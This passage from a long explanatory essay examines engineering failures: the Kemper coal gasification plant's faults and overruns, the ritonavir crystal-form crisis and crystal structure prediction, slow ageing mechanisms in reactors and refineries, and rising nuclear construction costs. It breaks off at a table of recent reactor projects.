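The lignite was often wetter than the design allowed or had particles of the wrong size. After changes in May and June 2017, two dryers could supply as much coal as three had before. The pilot had already shown that wet lignite was hard to feed, but it had not used coal from Kemper's own mine. Southern could have dug a trial pit there and run a large batch of the coal through one full-size dryer.

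Pieces of the gasifiers' heat-resistant lining broke off and blocked the removal of ash. A workshop had installed the lining badly, and it began to crumble while it was drying. Southern knew this before start-up but did not replace all of the lining, because the construction schedule did not allow the few extra weeks that would have taken.

Tubes in the superheaters, the parts of the coolers that make the steam hotter, leaked where they met their supports. Engineers then used finite element analysis, a standard way to calculate stresses, and found that the tubes were too thin at the welds. The same calculation before construction would probably have revealed the fault. Plugging the worst tubes stopped the leaks for a time, but GlobalSpec quotes the company as saying that the superheaters would need to be redesigned and replaced, which could take 18 to 24 months.

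The towers that washed the syngas sent too much dirty water to the treatment system, which could not handle it when both gasifiers ran at high rates. Lunsford blames damaged parts and the design of the trays inside the towers. Designers can calculate the normal flow through a tray, but they might have needed a full-size test to learn how the damage would occur.

Salts also formed in the equipment that purified the ammonia from this water, because the water's acidity was wrong for separating the dissolved gases. The chemistry of these salts is well known, but the water's composition depends on the coal and every earlier step, so the designers needed accurate material balances or a long trial with real water.

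Lunsford's list comes from the project, which had an interest in making the faults look fixable. An engineer's report filed with Mississippi regulators in May 2017 listed many problems, including chronic trouble with coal dust, according to GlobalSpec. But even Lunsford's list includes one fault that Southern knew about and another that it could have calculated.

### Was the technology too new?

Tom Fanning, Southern's chief executive, blamed much of the trouble on "unknown unknowns", according to a New York Times article reposted in Hagens Berman's *Whistleblower News*. The project's backers argued that delays and overruns are inevitable in innovative projects of this size.

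But the cost estimate had already risen by more than $4 billion before any coal entered a gasifier, so faults discovered in operation can explain at most the last billion dollars. Novelty could still have caused some of the earlier increase, because new equipment often needs more steel, pipes and controls than its designers first allowed for. The designers would have discovered this by completing the drawings, and starting those drawings earlier would have given regulators a better estimate.

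The dates suggest that Southern Company began building too soon. Construction started in the first half of 2011, but Southern's *Kemper County IGCC (tm) Project Preliminary Public Design Report*, issued in June 2012, describes the plant at the end of the engineering that precedes detailed design. Southern finished the technical sections of the *Kemper County IGCC Final Public Design Report* (2018) in October 2013, seven months before the plant was due to open. Reports can lag behind the engineering they describe, so these dates do not show exactly how complete the design was in 2011. Companies often start building before the design is finished, but this is riskier when much of the equipment is new, because any late change may mean rebuilding something.

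### Cheap gas and alleged concealment

Lunsford says the main reason for stopping was the price of natural gas. Long-term price forecasts had fallen by 60 to 70 per cent since 2010, and Kemper's turbines could burn natural gas without the gasifiers. This is a convincing reason not to spend two more years on repairs, especially as GlobalSpec reports that the cost of new superheaters would count towards the cap. But it does not explain why the plant was three years late or why its cost had tripled.

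Some insiders say managers hid the problems. The New York Times investigation that Fehrenbacher summarises found that Southern had "drastically understated the project's cost and timetable" and repeatedly tried to conceal its difficulties. The Energy and Policy Institute, which campaigns against utilities, published a participant's notes from a meeting in which a Southern official reportedly said the company had changed the schedule in the past to "protect ourselves". Brett Wingo, an engineer, had complained about the schedule, but Southern told PBS that one internal and one external investigation had found his claims unsubstantiated.

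Kelli Williams, a former construction manager, later sued to make the company repay $382 million of federal money. She alleged that it had lied about costs and delays to keep the payments coming. ENR's *Federal Suit Details Claimed Fraud in Failed $7.5B Clean Coal Project* describes these allegations. Southern Company still listed Kemper litigation among its risks when it reported its 2025 results.

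Concealment may have prolonged the project, though it could not have caused the leaking tubes or crumbling linings. If regulators had known in 2012 that the plant would cost over $6 billion, they might have told Southern to build only the gas turbines. Most likely, Southern won approval with an estimate made before most of the engineering was done, then built to a schedule based on that estimate. By the time the gasifiers ran, natural gas was so cheap that they were no longer worth repairing.

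### Other large energy plants

Kemper's overrun was far above the 40 per cent average for energy projects, but other large plants have done as badly. Kubic (2014), in *Construction Cost Growth for New Department of Energy Nuclear Facilities*, summarises the 1988 RAND study of very large projects. The 16 process plants in the RAND study cost an average of 1.67 times their estimates, and the worst cost 3.22 times its estimate, compared with about 3.1 times for Kemper.

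Proven technology does not prevent such overruns. Kubic compares two plants that turn natural gas into liquid fuel using the same Sasol process, each with a capacity of 34,000 barrels a day. The cost of the Oryx plant in Qatar rose from $850 million to $1.2 billion. The cost of the later Escravos plant in Nigeria rose from $1.7 billion to $10 billion, more than twice Kemper's percentage overrun. Kubic thinks the first Escravos estimate was based on Oryx. But Oryx stood inside an industrial complex that supplied many of its services, and Kubic suspects that the estimate allowed too little for these services and for the cost of building in Nigeria. The published records don't contain enough detail to prove this, but if Kubic is right, the estimate lacked information about the site.

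Duke Energy's Edwardsport plant in Indiana is a closer match to Kemper because it also gasifies coal to make electricity, although it does not capture carbon dioxide. It opened in 2013 after its cost rose from about $2 billion to $3.4 billion. David Schlissel, a consultant who testified against Kemper for the environmental group Sierra Club, told regulators in 2014 that Edwardsport's overruns had been a clear warning. He argued in a later report that both plants were expensive and unreliable. But Edwardsport went into service and kept running, which Kemper's gasifiers never did.

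The operators of Piñon Pine, an earlier American gasification plant in Nevada, gave up on it in 2001, mainly because they could not remove the fine dust that its filters collected. Southern's team at Wilsonville spent years working on filters and ash removal, and Lunsford does not list either system among Kemper's remaining faults. The long pilot programme apparently prevented this problem from recurring.

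The Great Plains plant in North Dakota has turned lignite into gas since 1984, using fourteen gasifiers of an established German design. Energy prices fell soon after it opened, its first owners defaulted on their loans, and the federal government later sold it for a small fraction of its cost. The new owner kept it running for decades and added carbon dioxide capture in 2000. Because the plant already worked, a buyer who paid little for it could make money even at low energy prices, whereas a buyer of Kemper's gasifiers would have had to replace the superheaters first.

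## Why can a drug suddenly crystallise in the wrong form?

Kemper's gasifiers never ran steadily, but a process can also fail after working for years. In 1998, factories that had been making one crystal form of Abbott Laboratories' HIV drug ritonavir could suddenly make only another, which was about half as soluble.

A crystal is a repeating arrangement of molecules, and many kinds of molecule can pack in more than one way. Chemists call the different crystals polymorphs. All polymorphs of a drug contain the same molecule, so they act identically once dissolved, but they can differ in how much dissolves and how fast. They can also differ in melting point, shape, and how well they filter and dry.

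At a given temperature and pressure, one polymorph is normally the most stable. The others are metastable, which means that they have more energy but may still last indefinitely, as diamond does although graphite is more stable. A metastable form dissolves better because molecules leave it more easily. In a dilute solution, its solubility exceeds that of the stable form by a factor of

*e*^(Δ*G*/*RT*)

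where Δ*G* is the difference in free energy per mole (the most stable form has the lowest free energy), *R* is the gas constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. Near room temperature *RT* is about 2.5 kilojoules per mole, so a difference of only 1.7 kilojoules per mole is enough to halve the solubility. That is less than 3 per cent of the energy needed to melt ritonavir.

A metastable form can therefore be attractive for a drug that barely dissolves. *Crystal engineering for poorly water-soluble drugs* gives the example of bazedoxifene acetate, an osteoporosis drug whose makers chose to sell a metastable form.

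### How crystals start and spread

Crystals grow from a supersaturated solution, which holds more of a substance than it can keep dissolved in the long run. Molecules in the solution constantly form tiny clusters, but most of these fall apart because creating a surface costs energy. In the simplest theory, a round cluster of radius *r* changes the energy by

4π*r*²*γ* − (4/3)π*r*³*g*

where *γ* is the energy cost per unit of surface and *g* is the energy released per unit of volume. This total rises until *r* reaches 2*γ*/*g* and then falls, so a cluster that passes this size tends to keep growing. The formation of such a cluster is called nucleation, and the energy barrier it has to overcome is 16π*γ*³/3*g*².

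A less stable form can have the lower barrier. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it releases 20 per cent less energy than the stable form, but its surface also takes 20 per cent less energy to create. Its barrier is then 0.8³/0.8², or 80 per cent, of the stable form's. If the barriers are 40 and 50 times the typical thermal energy of a molecule, the less stable form nucleates about 22,000 times faster. It might appear in an hour when the stable form would take two and a half years. Chemists have long observed that less stable forms often appear first, a tendency known as Ostwald's rule of stages.

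Nucleation can begin anywhere in the liquid, so it is more likely in a larger vessel. At the same supersaturation, a vessel 1,000 times larger would produce its first nucleus of the stable form in about 22 hours instead of two and a half years. This may be one reason new forms appear during scale-up.

A seed crystal removes the wait because it is already large enough to grow. A solution that has stopped depositing the old form is still supersaturated for the more stable one, so the more stable crystals keep growing while the old ones dissolve. *Disappearing Polymorphs Revisited* (Bučar, Lancaster and Bernstein, 2015) estimates that a speck too small to see could contain up to 10 billion seeds. A worker could easily carry such a speck between buildings.

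In a 1995 review, the chemists Jack Dunitz and Joel Bernstein collected cases in which a familiar crystal form became hard to make after a new one appeared. They blamed accidental seeding, though they acknowledged that nobody had directly observed the seeds. They also argued that a vanished form can always be made again under the right conditions.

A court case over the ulcer drug ranitidine supports both arguments. In April 1980, a pilot-plant batch at the British company Glaxo contained a new crystal form, and within a few batches the old recipe no longer produced the old form. Rival companies later tried the recipe, starting from commercial ranitidine that was already in the new form, and also got almost exclusively the new form. One rival, Novopharm, argued that Glaxo had never made the old form, and its lawyer ridiculed the belief in airborne seeds. In 1993, two Oxford chemists synthesised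 the drug from scratch, followed the recipe and obtained the old form three times.

### How Abbott lost control of ritonavir

Abbott launched ritonavir in 1996. The body cannot absorb solid ritonavir, so the capsules contained it dissolved in ethanol and water. Abbott knew of only one crystal form, now called form I. The solution in the capsules was nearly saturated with respect to form I, which left almost no margin if a less soluble form appeared.

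In 1998 several batches of capsules failed a dissolution test because crystals of a previously unknown polymorph of the drug, form II, had grown inside them. *Polymorph Impact on the Bioavailability and Stability of Poorly Soluble Drugs* reports that form II is about 50 per cent less soluble than form I. Almost half the dissolved drug in a capsule nearly saturated with respect to form I could therefore crystallise as form II.

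Bučar and colleagues reproduce statements from the time in which Abbott officials said that, within five or six weeks, form II had contaminated every place where the product was. Staff rebuilt production lines and looked for clean sites elsewhere but could not get rid of form II. They eventually turned to "figuring out how to live in a Form II world".

Abbott temporarily withdrew the capsules. According to Bučar and colleagues, this left tens of thousands of AIDS patients without medication and cost the company an estimated $250 million or more in revenue. Researchers later crystallised form I again in laboratories that had previously contained form II. But Abbott restored the supply with a new capsule containing ritonavir dissolved in an oily liquid. Regulators approved it in 1999.

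The reason form II took so long to appear is only partly clear. A ritonavir molecule has to twist into an unusual shape to fit into this form, but the molecules can then form a more complete set of hydrogen bonds, which makes the crystal more stable. Investigators found that ritonavir can break down into a substance with a similar shape. Their explanation, still a conjecture, is that some of this substance crystallised where solvent had evaporated and then acted as the first seed.

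Abbott did not know that form II existed or how soluble it was, but it might have discovered both by experiment. A later screen of about 2,000 crystallisation experiments produced form II. *Crystal size, shape, and conformational changes drive both the disappearance and reappearance* (Sacchi, Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports that grinding the drug in a ball mill easily produced form II, and that the same method recovered form I. However, these researchers worked after form II had become common, so stray seeds may have helped, and they knew what to look for. Even without knowing about form II, Abbott could have left a wider margin below saturation.

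### Rotigotine, paroxetine and a semiconductor

The Belgian company UCB sells rotigotine, a drug for Parkinson's disease, in a skin patch. Chemists had worked with rotigotine since the 1980s and seen only one crystal form. In 2008, snow-like crystals of a more stable form appeared in the patches. UCB kept supplying Europe by refrigerating the patches, but American patients temporarily lost the product. In 2012, the US regulator approved a version that needed no refrigeration.

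In late 1984, while the drug company Beecham was scaling up production of the antidepressant paroxetine, a new crystal form appeared at two of its British sites within a few weeks. The new form was easier to handle than the old one, and the company eventually sold the drug in that form. It contains water, so strictly speaking it is a hydrate and not a polymorph of the old form.

*Polymorph Screening and Investigation of Charge Transport of ditBuC6-BTBT* describes a laboratory case in which the first crystals of an organic compound lasted for several months at room temperature. After the researchers discovered a more stable form, new crystals of the first form converted to it within days. A year later, the original procedure yielded only the more stable form. The researchers blame stray seeds, which fits the timing, although they did not observe the seeds.

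### Predicting a crystal from its molecule

Crystal structure prediction starts from a drawing of the molecule. A program generates thousands or millions of possible packings by varying the molecule's shape, its orientation and the dimensions of the repeating unit. It ranks them by a quick estimate of their energy, discards the worst, and recalculates the energies of the rest with slower, more accurate methods. The best methods usually rely on density functional theory (DFT), which approximates the energy of the electrons. A final step may add the effect of thermal vibrations. The structure with the lowest free energy should be the most stable polymorph.

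Polymorphs of the same compound typically differ in energy by only 1 to 2 kilojoules per mole, while widely used density functional theory (DFT) methods have errors of about 3 kilojoules per mole. An error of that size changes a predicted solubility ratio by a factor of more than three.

The Cambridge Crystallographic Data Centre tests these methods by asking research groups to predict unpublished crystal structures. Its seventh blind test ran from 2020 to 2022 and drew 28 groups. *The seventh blind test of crystal structure prediction* (Hunnisett, Nyman and colleagues, 2024) reports how well the groups generated the right structures. A companion paper with the same main title (Hunnisett, Francia and colleagues, 2024) covers a separate exercise in which groups ranked structures that the organisers supplied. The table shows the results for three compounds chosen to resemble practical work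 on drugs and farm chemicals.

| Compound | Groups that generated both known forms | Ranking of the two forms |
|---|---|---|
| XXXI | 8 | Calculated difference mostly 1–2 kJ/mol, too small to trust |
| XXXII | 2 of 13 | Only four groups had the right order |
| XXXIII | 4 of 14 | 14 of 17 groups had the right order |

Compound XXXIII is the closest to ritonavir, because one of its forms became hard to make after chemists isolated the other. Every group that used DFT on the whole crystal correctly ranked the later form first. But these groups were ranking a list of structures that already included it, and most groups that had to generate the structures themselves missed at least one of the two forms.

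For compound XXXII, no method placed either known form within 3 kilojoules per mole of the lowest-energy structure. Either all the methods were wrong or chemists have not yet made the most stable form. Hunnisett and colleagues consider the second explanation possible, because experiments had shown signs of several other forms whose structures nobody could determine. Ranking the supplied structures of this compound also took one group about 4.4 million hours of processor time, equivalent to 500 years on a single core.

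Predictions are better for simpler molecules. *Predictive crystallography at scale* (Taylor, Butler and Day, 2024) tested a method that needs less computing on more than 1,000 small, rigid molecules. The method found 99.4 per cent of the known structures and ranked 74 per cent of them among the most stable, allowing for the uncertainty due to heat. Many drugs are larger and flexible, so a search has to cover many more shapes.

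Predicting crystal structures now takes less computation. Martin and Day (2026), in *Fast Molecular Crystal Structure Prediction Using Sampling by Analogy*, needed far fewer trial structures when they started from the predicted crystals of similar molecules, though they too used rigid molecules. According to *MolCryst-MLIPs* (2026), machine-learning models trained on DFT results can now approach DFT's accuracy with a fraction of the computation. However, even a model that matched DFT perfectly would reproduce its errors.

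### Would a calculation have revealed form II?

Chemists could not have predicted ritonavir's second crystal form by computer in the 1990s. The largest molecule in the first blind test of crystal structure prediction, which began in 1998, had 28 atoms, while ritonavir has 98. In the next two tests, the groups largely failed to predict the crystal structures of the flexible molecules.

Chemists at the American drug company Merck have since applied modern methods to ritonavir in *Predicting the ritonavir crisis by revisiting the polymorph landscape* (Iuzzolino, Kelly and colleagues, 2025). They calculated that form II had the lowest free energy of all the structures they generated, 1.62 kilojoules per mole below form I. The measured difference is roughly 2 to 3 kilojoules per mole. The calculated difference implies that form II is about half as soluble as form I, which was too large a loss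 for Abbott's capsules.

The result is uncertain. Iuzzolino and colleagues give the nearest undiscovered structure a 2 per cent chance of being more stable than form I, although its calculated energy was 3.89 kilojoules per mole higher. This implies a standard error of about 1.9 kilojoules per mole in the difference between two forms. If the same error applies to forms I and II, the calculation would have shown about an 80 per cent chance that form II was more stable, which would still have justified a determined search for it.

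The Merck team also already knew the answer. They point out that a prediction program might have discarded form II early because its molecules have an unfavourable shape. A stronger test would be to publish predictions for many new drugs and then compare them with the forms chemists find.

Current searches cannot find some forms. More than twenty years after the capsules failed, two groups independently reported another polymorph, form III. *A study on the stability of ritonavir form III processed in orbit* describes how to make it by melting form II at about 130°C and holding it at 80°C for a day. Form III's repeating pattern involves four molecules in different positions, but the Merck search covered only patterns based on one. Iuzzolino and colleagues say that searching patterns based on more than two molecules is currently unfeasible. Form III poses little danger to production because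 it is about 6 kilojoules per mole less stable than form I, but the most stable forms of other drugs can have patterns this complicated.

### Knowing that a form exists and knowing when it will appear

These calculations compare the energies of finished crystals. They don't predict when a crystal will first appear, which depends on nucleation. Standard crystal structure prediction leaves nucleation out, and Iuzzolino and colleagues say chemists still model it poorly. In the invented example above, a 25 per cent difference in the nucleation barrier changed the wait from an hour to two and a half years. The wait also depends on impurities and dust, so even with a perfect theory, chemists would need to measure what was in the tank.

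Many predicted forms may therefore never cause trouble. *Frontiers of molecular crystal structure prediction for pharmaceuticals and functional organic materials* cites an estimate that chemists have not yet found the most stable form of 15 to 45 per cent of small-molecule drugs. The estimate comes from calculated energies, so errors in those energies could make it too high. Even if it is right, most of these drugs have stayed on the market without a crisis like ritonavir's.

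A company can protect itself against a more stable crystal form without knowing when it might appear. If a calculation suggests that such a form exists, the company's chemists can try to make it, measure its solubility and design a product that would still work if it appeared. If they cannot make it, they can still design the product to tolerate the predicted loss of solubility.

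## Which faults appear only after years of operation?

Ritonavir's second crystal form appeared two years after the drug went on sale. Faults in metal, graphite and silicon can take decades to appear. By the time such a fault shows up in the first plant, companies may have built many more plants with the same fault.

### Five slow mechanisms

Stress corrosion cracking requires a susceptible metal, steady tension and a particular chemical environment at the same time. The liquid attacks the boundaries between the metal's grains, the tension opens a crack there, and the crack exposes fresh metal to attack. Much of the metal's life can pass before a crack forms. Staehle (2006) argues in *Serious Concerns and Actions for Mitigating Future Degradation in Modern Steam Generators* that the preparatory steps, such as the build-up of corrosive chemicals in a crevice, might take decades. A short test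 with clean water and a clean surface leaves out those steps.

Creep is the slow stretching of a hot part under a steady load. As atoms migrate through the metal, tiny holes form and eventually join up. Engineers often predict a part's life from short tests at higher temperatures, assuming that, for a given load, *T*(20 + log *t*) is the same at every temperature, where *T* is the absolute temperature and *t* is the number of hours until the part breaks. By this rule, a steel that breaks after 1,000 hours at 650°C should last about 71 years at 550°C, but only 2.4 years at 600°C. The rule fails if the steel changes. Some power-station steels with about 12 per cent chromium did well in early creep tests but later weakened much sooner than expected, because new particles slowly grew and consumed the finer particles that strengthened the steel.

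Hydrogen attack happens in hot steel that holds hydrogen under pressure. Hydrogen atoms are small enough to move into the steel, where they react with its carbon to form methane. The methane molecules are too large to escape, so pressure builds until tiny fissures open and link into cracks. The wall keeps its thickness and usually looks sound until the damage is advanced.

Radiation damage occurs when neutrons in a reactor knock atoms out of place. Steel becomes brittle, while graphite first shrinks and later swells. These effects depend on the total dose, so a short test at the normal dose rate shows only the early behaviour. A research reactor can deliver the same dose sooner, but the displaced atoms then have less time to move back, so the damage may differ.

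Catalysts decay because carbon covers them, impurities stick to them, or their metal particles merge and lose surface area. Suppose a catalyst loses 0.1 per cent of its remaining activity each day. In a five-day trial it would lose 0.5 per cent, which is probably too small to measure, but after two years it would have lost about half its activity.

### Ageing a sample by heating it

Since few companies can wait twenty years for a test result, engineers speed up ageing with heat. The Arrhenius formula says how much faster a reaction runs at the test temperature *T*₂ than at the working temperature *T*₁:

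acceleration factor = *e*^((*E*/*k*)(1/*T*₁ − 1/*T*₂))

Both temperatures are absolute. *E* is the activation energy, the barrier atoms must overcome to react, and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 0.0000862 electronvolts (eV) per degree.

A part that will work at 25°C (298 K) might survive a test of 1,000 hours at 85°C (358 K). If the activation energy is 0.7 eV, the part ages 96 times faster in the test than in use, so the test is equivalent to about 11 years of use. If the activation energy is 0.4 eV, the part ages only 13.6 times faster, and the test is equivalent to about 1.5 years. An engineer who wrongly assumed the higher value would overestimate the part's life sevenfold.

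Engineers can measure the activation energy by timing failures at several temperatures, but the cooler tests are slow. With an activation energy of 0.7 eV, a part that fails after 1,000 hours at 85°C would take two years to fail at 45°C.

A second failure mechanism can make the prediction wrong even if the activation energy of the first is right. In an invented example, a seal fails after 1,000 hours at 85°C and has an activation energy of 0.7 eV. A solder joint in the same part would fail after 3,000 hours at 85°C and has an activation energy of 0.4 eV. The engineers see only the seal fail and predict a life of 11 years at 25°C, but at that temperature the joint fails first, after less than five years. The test can also underestimate the part's life. If the seal softens at 70°C, testing at 85°C destroys a part that would have worked well at 25°C, and the company may reject a good design.

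### Cracked tubes in steam generators

A pressurised water reactor sends hot radioactive water through thousands of thin tubes to boil the clean water around them. Designers made most of the early tubes from a nickel alloy called Alloy 600, or Inconel. Coriou, Grall and colleagues (1960), in *Stress corrosion cracking of Inconel in high temperature water*, had found that samples stressed slightly beyond the point at which the metal would spring back could break completely within three months in water at 350°C.

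Reactor tubes are cooler than the laboratory samples and usually under less stress. With a commonly used activation energy of about 1.9 eV, three months at 350°C is equivalent to about a year and a half at 320°C. Engineers also often assume that halving the stress makes cracking take sixteen times as long, which would extend the year and a half to 24 years. Tubes could therefore run well for decades even though a laboratory sample failed in three months.

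French and American tests contradicted each other, according to Pinard Legry (2016) in *The saga of Alloy 600 at the Commissariat à l'Énergie Atomique*, so the warning was unclear. By 1975, several laboratories had produced cracks in such alloys, but *Review of the stress corrosion cracking of Inconel 600* reported that only a fraction of a per cent of tubes had failed in service. That is still a serious number in a generator with up to 16,000 tubes. If one tube in 200 will crack, a test of 20 samples has a 90 per cent chance of missing the problem.

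In the early 1970s, the water's chemistry thinned the tubes in nuclear steam generators. Later in the decade, corrosion of the support plates squeezed and dented the tubes. Nuclear Engineering International reports that denting caused over 80 per cent of tube repairs in early 1977 but under 4 per cent by the end of 1982. Stress corrosion then became the main reason for repairs.

Owners of American nuclear plants began replacing whole steam generators in 1980. *Regulatory Perspective on Steam Generator Tube Operating Experience* (Karwoski, Miller and Morgan, 2005) reports that they had done so at 39 plants by 2005, and that tube damage had contributed to the closure of six reactors. Replacing a plant's steam generators typically cost more than $100 million.

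The first replacements used Alloy 600 that the makers had baked at about 705°C for 10 to 15 hours to resist cracking. It did much better, but in 2002 inspectors confirmed cracks in such tubes at the Seabrook plant, after the equivalent of 9.7 years at full power. The main cause was stress left by a flaw in how the maker had processed the tubes, which tests on properly processed samples would not have revealed.

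Most replacements since 1989 have used Alloy 690, which contains about twice as much chromium as Alloy 600. In *Stress corrosion cracking of alloys 600 and 690 in all-volatile-treated water*, 78 of 520 Alloy 600 samples cracked and no Alloy 690 samples did, although the Alloy 690 samples spent less time in the water. Heat-treated Alloy 690 had still not cracked in American steam generators by June 2024, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Steam Generator Tube Issues*. In this case the heated tests ranked the two alloys correctly. Coriou's team had also given designers a reason to look for the problem before most of the plants were built.

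### A fault in solar cells that needed light as well as heat

In 2012, researchers at the German company Schott Solar reported that a newer type of silicon solar cell lost power when it was warm and in the light. Engineers call this light- and elevated-temperature-induced degradation. It can take hundreds of hours at 75°C, or years outdoors, to appear. The worst-affected panels lost about 10 per cent of their output. Hydrogen, which enters the silicon from a coating when manufacturers heat the cell, is the main suspected cause, but researchers still debate the exact defect.

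A standard durability test keeps panels at 85°C in humid air for 1,000 hours, but in the dark, so it barely triggers this fault. The usual light tests were too cool or too short to reveal it. A harsher test could also miss the fault if the panel is measured only at the end, because the lost power eventually returns with enough heat and light. The owner of such a panel would still go several years without full output.

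Factories make solar cells in huge numbers, so some affected panels reached customers before every manufacturer had a remedy. But once manufacturers knew which test conditions to combine, they could change their heating steps and test new cells within weeks instead of waiting years for each result. A technical standard for detecting the fault followed in 2022.

### Cracked pipes in French reactors

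On 21 October 2021 the French utility EDF reported flaws near welds in the emergency cooling pipes of its Civaux 1 reactor. It shut the similar Civaux 2 reactor the next month and found the same flaws, according to *Stress corrosion phenomenon detected on Civaux 1 and 2, Chooz B2* (2022), a notice from the French nuclear regulator, ASN. The cause was stress corrosion, which ASN had not expected there because engineers considered the pipes' stainless steel resistant to it.

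EDF was somewhat lucky to find the cracks. Inspectors found them in a routine ultrasonic check, done every ten years mainly to look for fatigue from repeated heating and cooling. The method was worse at detecting stress corrosion, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Counting the cost of cracking*. Earlier checks may therefore have missed some cracks.

By May 2022, EDF had 12 reactors shut for inspection, Nuclear Engineering International reported. EDF's French nuclear output fell from about 361 terawatt-hours in 2021 to 279 in 2022, and the company lost €17.9 billion that year. The cracks caused only part of the drop in output and the financial loss. ASN also points to planned upgrades and to maintenance that the pandemic had delayed. A government price cap added to EDF's losses.

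Investigators mainly blamed the layout of the pipes. Hot and cold water can settle in layers in some long horizontal sections, which bends the metal. The designers could probably have calculated these stresses if they had known about the layers, but they had little reason to think the stresses would crack stainless steel in such clean water. Because EDF had built its reactors to a few standard designs, a crack in one meant many others might be cracked too. In 2023 EDF found further cracks in welds that builders had repaired during construction, and had to check hundreds more welds.

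### Graphite bricks that nobody can replace

Britain's advanced gas-cooled reactors have cores of graphite bricks, with channels for fuel and control rods. Radiation changes the inside of each brick faster than the outside. Early in a brick's life this stretches the inner surface, and a few bricks crack there. Later the stress reverses, and cracks start at the keyways, the slots on the outside that hold neighbouring bricks together. *Graphite core ageing*, from the British nuclear regulator ONR, explains that these later cracks can spread to many bricks. If the core became badly distorted, the control rods might not go in.

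Hunterston B in Scotland started up in 1976. In 2015, inspectors found its first two keyway cracks in a reactor with about 3,000 bricks (BBC's *New cracks in Hunterston reactor*). According to NS Energy, EDF, which also owns the British reactors, said its models had predicted that such cracks would start around then.

The models were less accurate about the rate of later cracking. In 2018 EDF said that new cracks were appearing at a "slightly higher rate than modelled", as quoted in East Devon Watch's *Another safety setback for another EDF nuclear reactor* (2018). The cracks averaged about 2 mm wide, while EDF's safety analysis allowed 10 mm on the inside of a fuel channel, according to NucNet. Despite this wide margin, the reactor stayed shut for more than two years while EDF made its case for restarting it. Both Hunterston reactors had closed for good by January 2022, about a year earlier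 than EDF had hoped but after some 45 years of service.

### The Anacortes explosion

On 2 April 2010 a heat exchanger dating from 1971 burst at Tesoro's oil refinery in Anacortes, Washington. It released hydrogen and naphtha, a liquid similar to petrol, at more than 260°C, and the fire killed seven workers. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Catastrophic Rupture of Heat Exchanger* (2014), hydrogen attack had weakened the exchanger.

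Refiners choose steel for such equipment using Nelson curves, which George Nelson first drew in 1949 from reports of past failures. Each curve is a line on a graph of temperature against hydrogen pressure, and hydrogen attack is not supposed to happen below it. Using a computer model, the Board estimated that the burst section had run below the line for ordinary carbon steel. The coolest damaged part had run as much as 67°C below it.

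Those temperatures are uncertain because neither Tesoro nor the previous owner, Shell, had put thermometers between the exchangers, so the U.S. Chemical Safety Board had to assume how dirt had built up inside them. But the conclusion does not depend on this one model. The Board's *Preventive Maintenance* says the curves then in use left out several other failures that had occurred below the line.

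A curve drawn from reported failures can make operating conditions look safe when no equipment has run under them for as long as forty years, or when nobody has noticed the damage. A single line for all carbon steel also failed to account for the high stresses around the Anacortes exchanger's welds, which its makers had not heated after welding to relieve the stress.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board estimates that the hottest section, which had a protective stainless steel lining, sometimes ran above the curve. If Tesoro had taken measurements and found this out, its own rules would have required an inspection for hydrogen attack. That inspection might still have missed the cracks, which are microscopic at first. Refiners revised the curves in 2016, but the Board's *Preventing High Temperature Hydrogen Attack (HTHA)* warns that equipment operated within the new limits can still fail.

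### Predicting a part's life, or planning for its failure

Lifetime models work best when engineers can measure what drives the damage. Graphite ages mainly with its radiation dose, which operators know well, and EDF Energy also cuts samples from the bricks. Before inspecting a core, EDF states how many cracks it expects to find, so the inspection is a fair test of the model. Even so, the ONR's *EC 371321 / 371221 Long Term KWR Cracking Safety Case Graphite Assessment* (2024), which covers two other power stations, records EDF's view that its forecasts of how far cracks will open are very uncertain. EDF vouched for the forecasts only until at least six months after the next inspection. It also found errors in its supporting calculations during the review, but expected them to make little difference.

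Stress corrosion is harder to forecast because it depends on the stress and chemistry at particular spots, which operators rarely measure. In 2024, inspectors at the closed Palisades plant in Michigan found signs of cracking in 1,163 of its more than 16,000 steam generator tubes. According to RBN Energy, this was far more than estimates based on the plant's operating history. The tubes were made of Alloy 600 without the improved heat treatment. The plant had also been shut since 2022, so conditions during the shutdown may have contributed. *Summary of Stress Corrosion Crack Initiation Measurements* (2024) describes American research into how a metal's surface changes before a crack starts, which must be understood to make better predictions. Weapons laboratories have a similar problem predicting how plutonium ages, because its own radioactivity slowly damages it.

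Inspection can make up for a poor forecast if cracks grow slowly enough. Suppose a crack takes ten years to grow from a detectable size to a dangerous one, and each inspection has a 70 per cent chance of finding it. Three independent inspections during those ten years would have less than a 3 per cent chance of all missing it. But inspections are not independent if they all use a method that is poor at finding that kind of crack, as may have happened in France.

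A wrong forecast of how long a part will last does less harm if the part can be replaced. Owners of American reactors could replace their steam generators and keep running, but a British gas-cooled reactor has to close when its graphite wears out. A more resistant material can make a precise forecast unnecessary. The Board says that high-chromium steels resist hydrogen attack far better than carbon steel, and Tesoro used better steel in the replacements at Anacortes.

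A company can also plan for a plant to have a short life. Chemical companies already do this with catalysts, which they expect to replace every few years. If investors want a 10 per cent return, a $100 million plant has to earn them about $10.6 million a year over thirty years, or $16.3 million a year over ten. Cutting the planned life by two thirds therefore raises the annual cost of the capital by only about half. The company would still need to know that nothing could fail dangerously within the ten years, but accelerated tests are more reliable over ten years than over thirty because they do not have to extrapolate as far.

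## Why have nuclear reactors often become dearer with repetition?

Nuclear reactors have often become more expensive as companies built more of them, a pattern known as negative learning. Companies usually expect later copies of a plant to cost less than the first. Costs rose most steeply in the United States and more gradually in France. South Korea and China have largely avoided the increase with similar reactors, so reactor physics is unlikely to be the main cause.

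### Four recent projects

Western countries started few reactors between the early 1990s and the mid-2000s. These four projects followed the gap.

| Project | Budget | Final or latest cost | Planned start | Actual or latest start | Causes named by reviewers or the owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olkiluoto 3, Finland | About €3 billion | About €11 billion | 2009 | 2023 | Unfinished design, inexperienced subcontractors |
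| Flamanville 3, France | €3.3 billion | €23.7 billion | 2012 | 2024 | Underestimated difficulty, lost skills, poor welds |
| Vogtle 3 and 4, Georgia | $14 billion | About $35 billion | 2016–17 | 2023–24 | Unfinished design, faulty modules, slow site work |
| Hinkley Point C, England | £18 billion | £35 billion | 2025 | 2030 | Changes to meet British rules, slow site work |

Vogtle uses the AP1000, a design from the American company Westinghouse. The other three projects use the EPR, a large French and German design.

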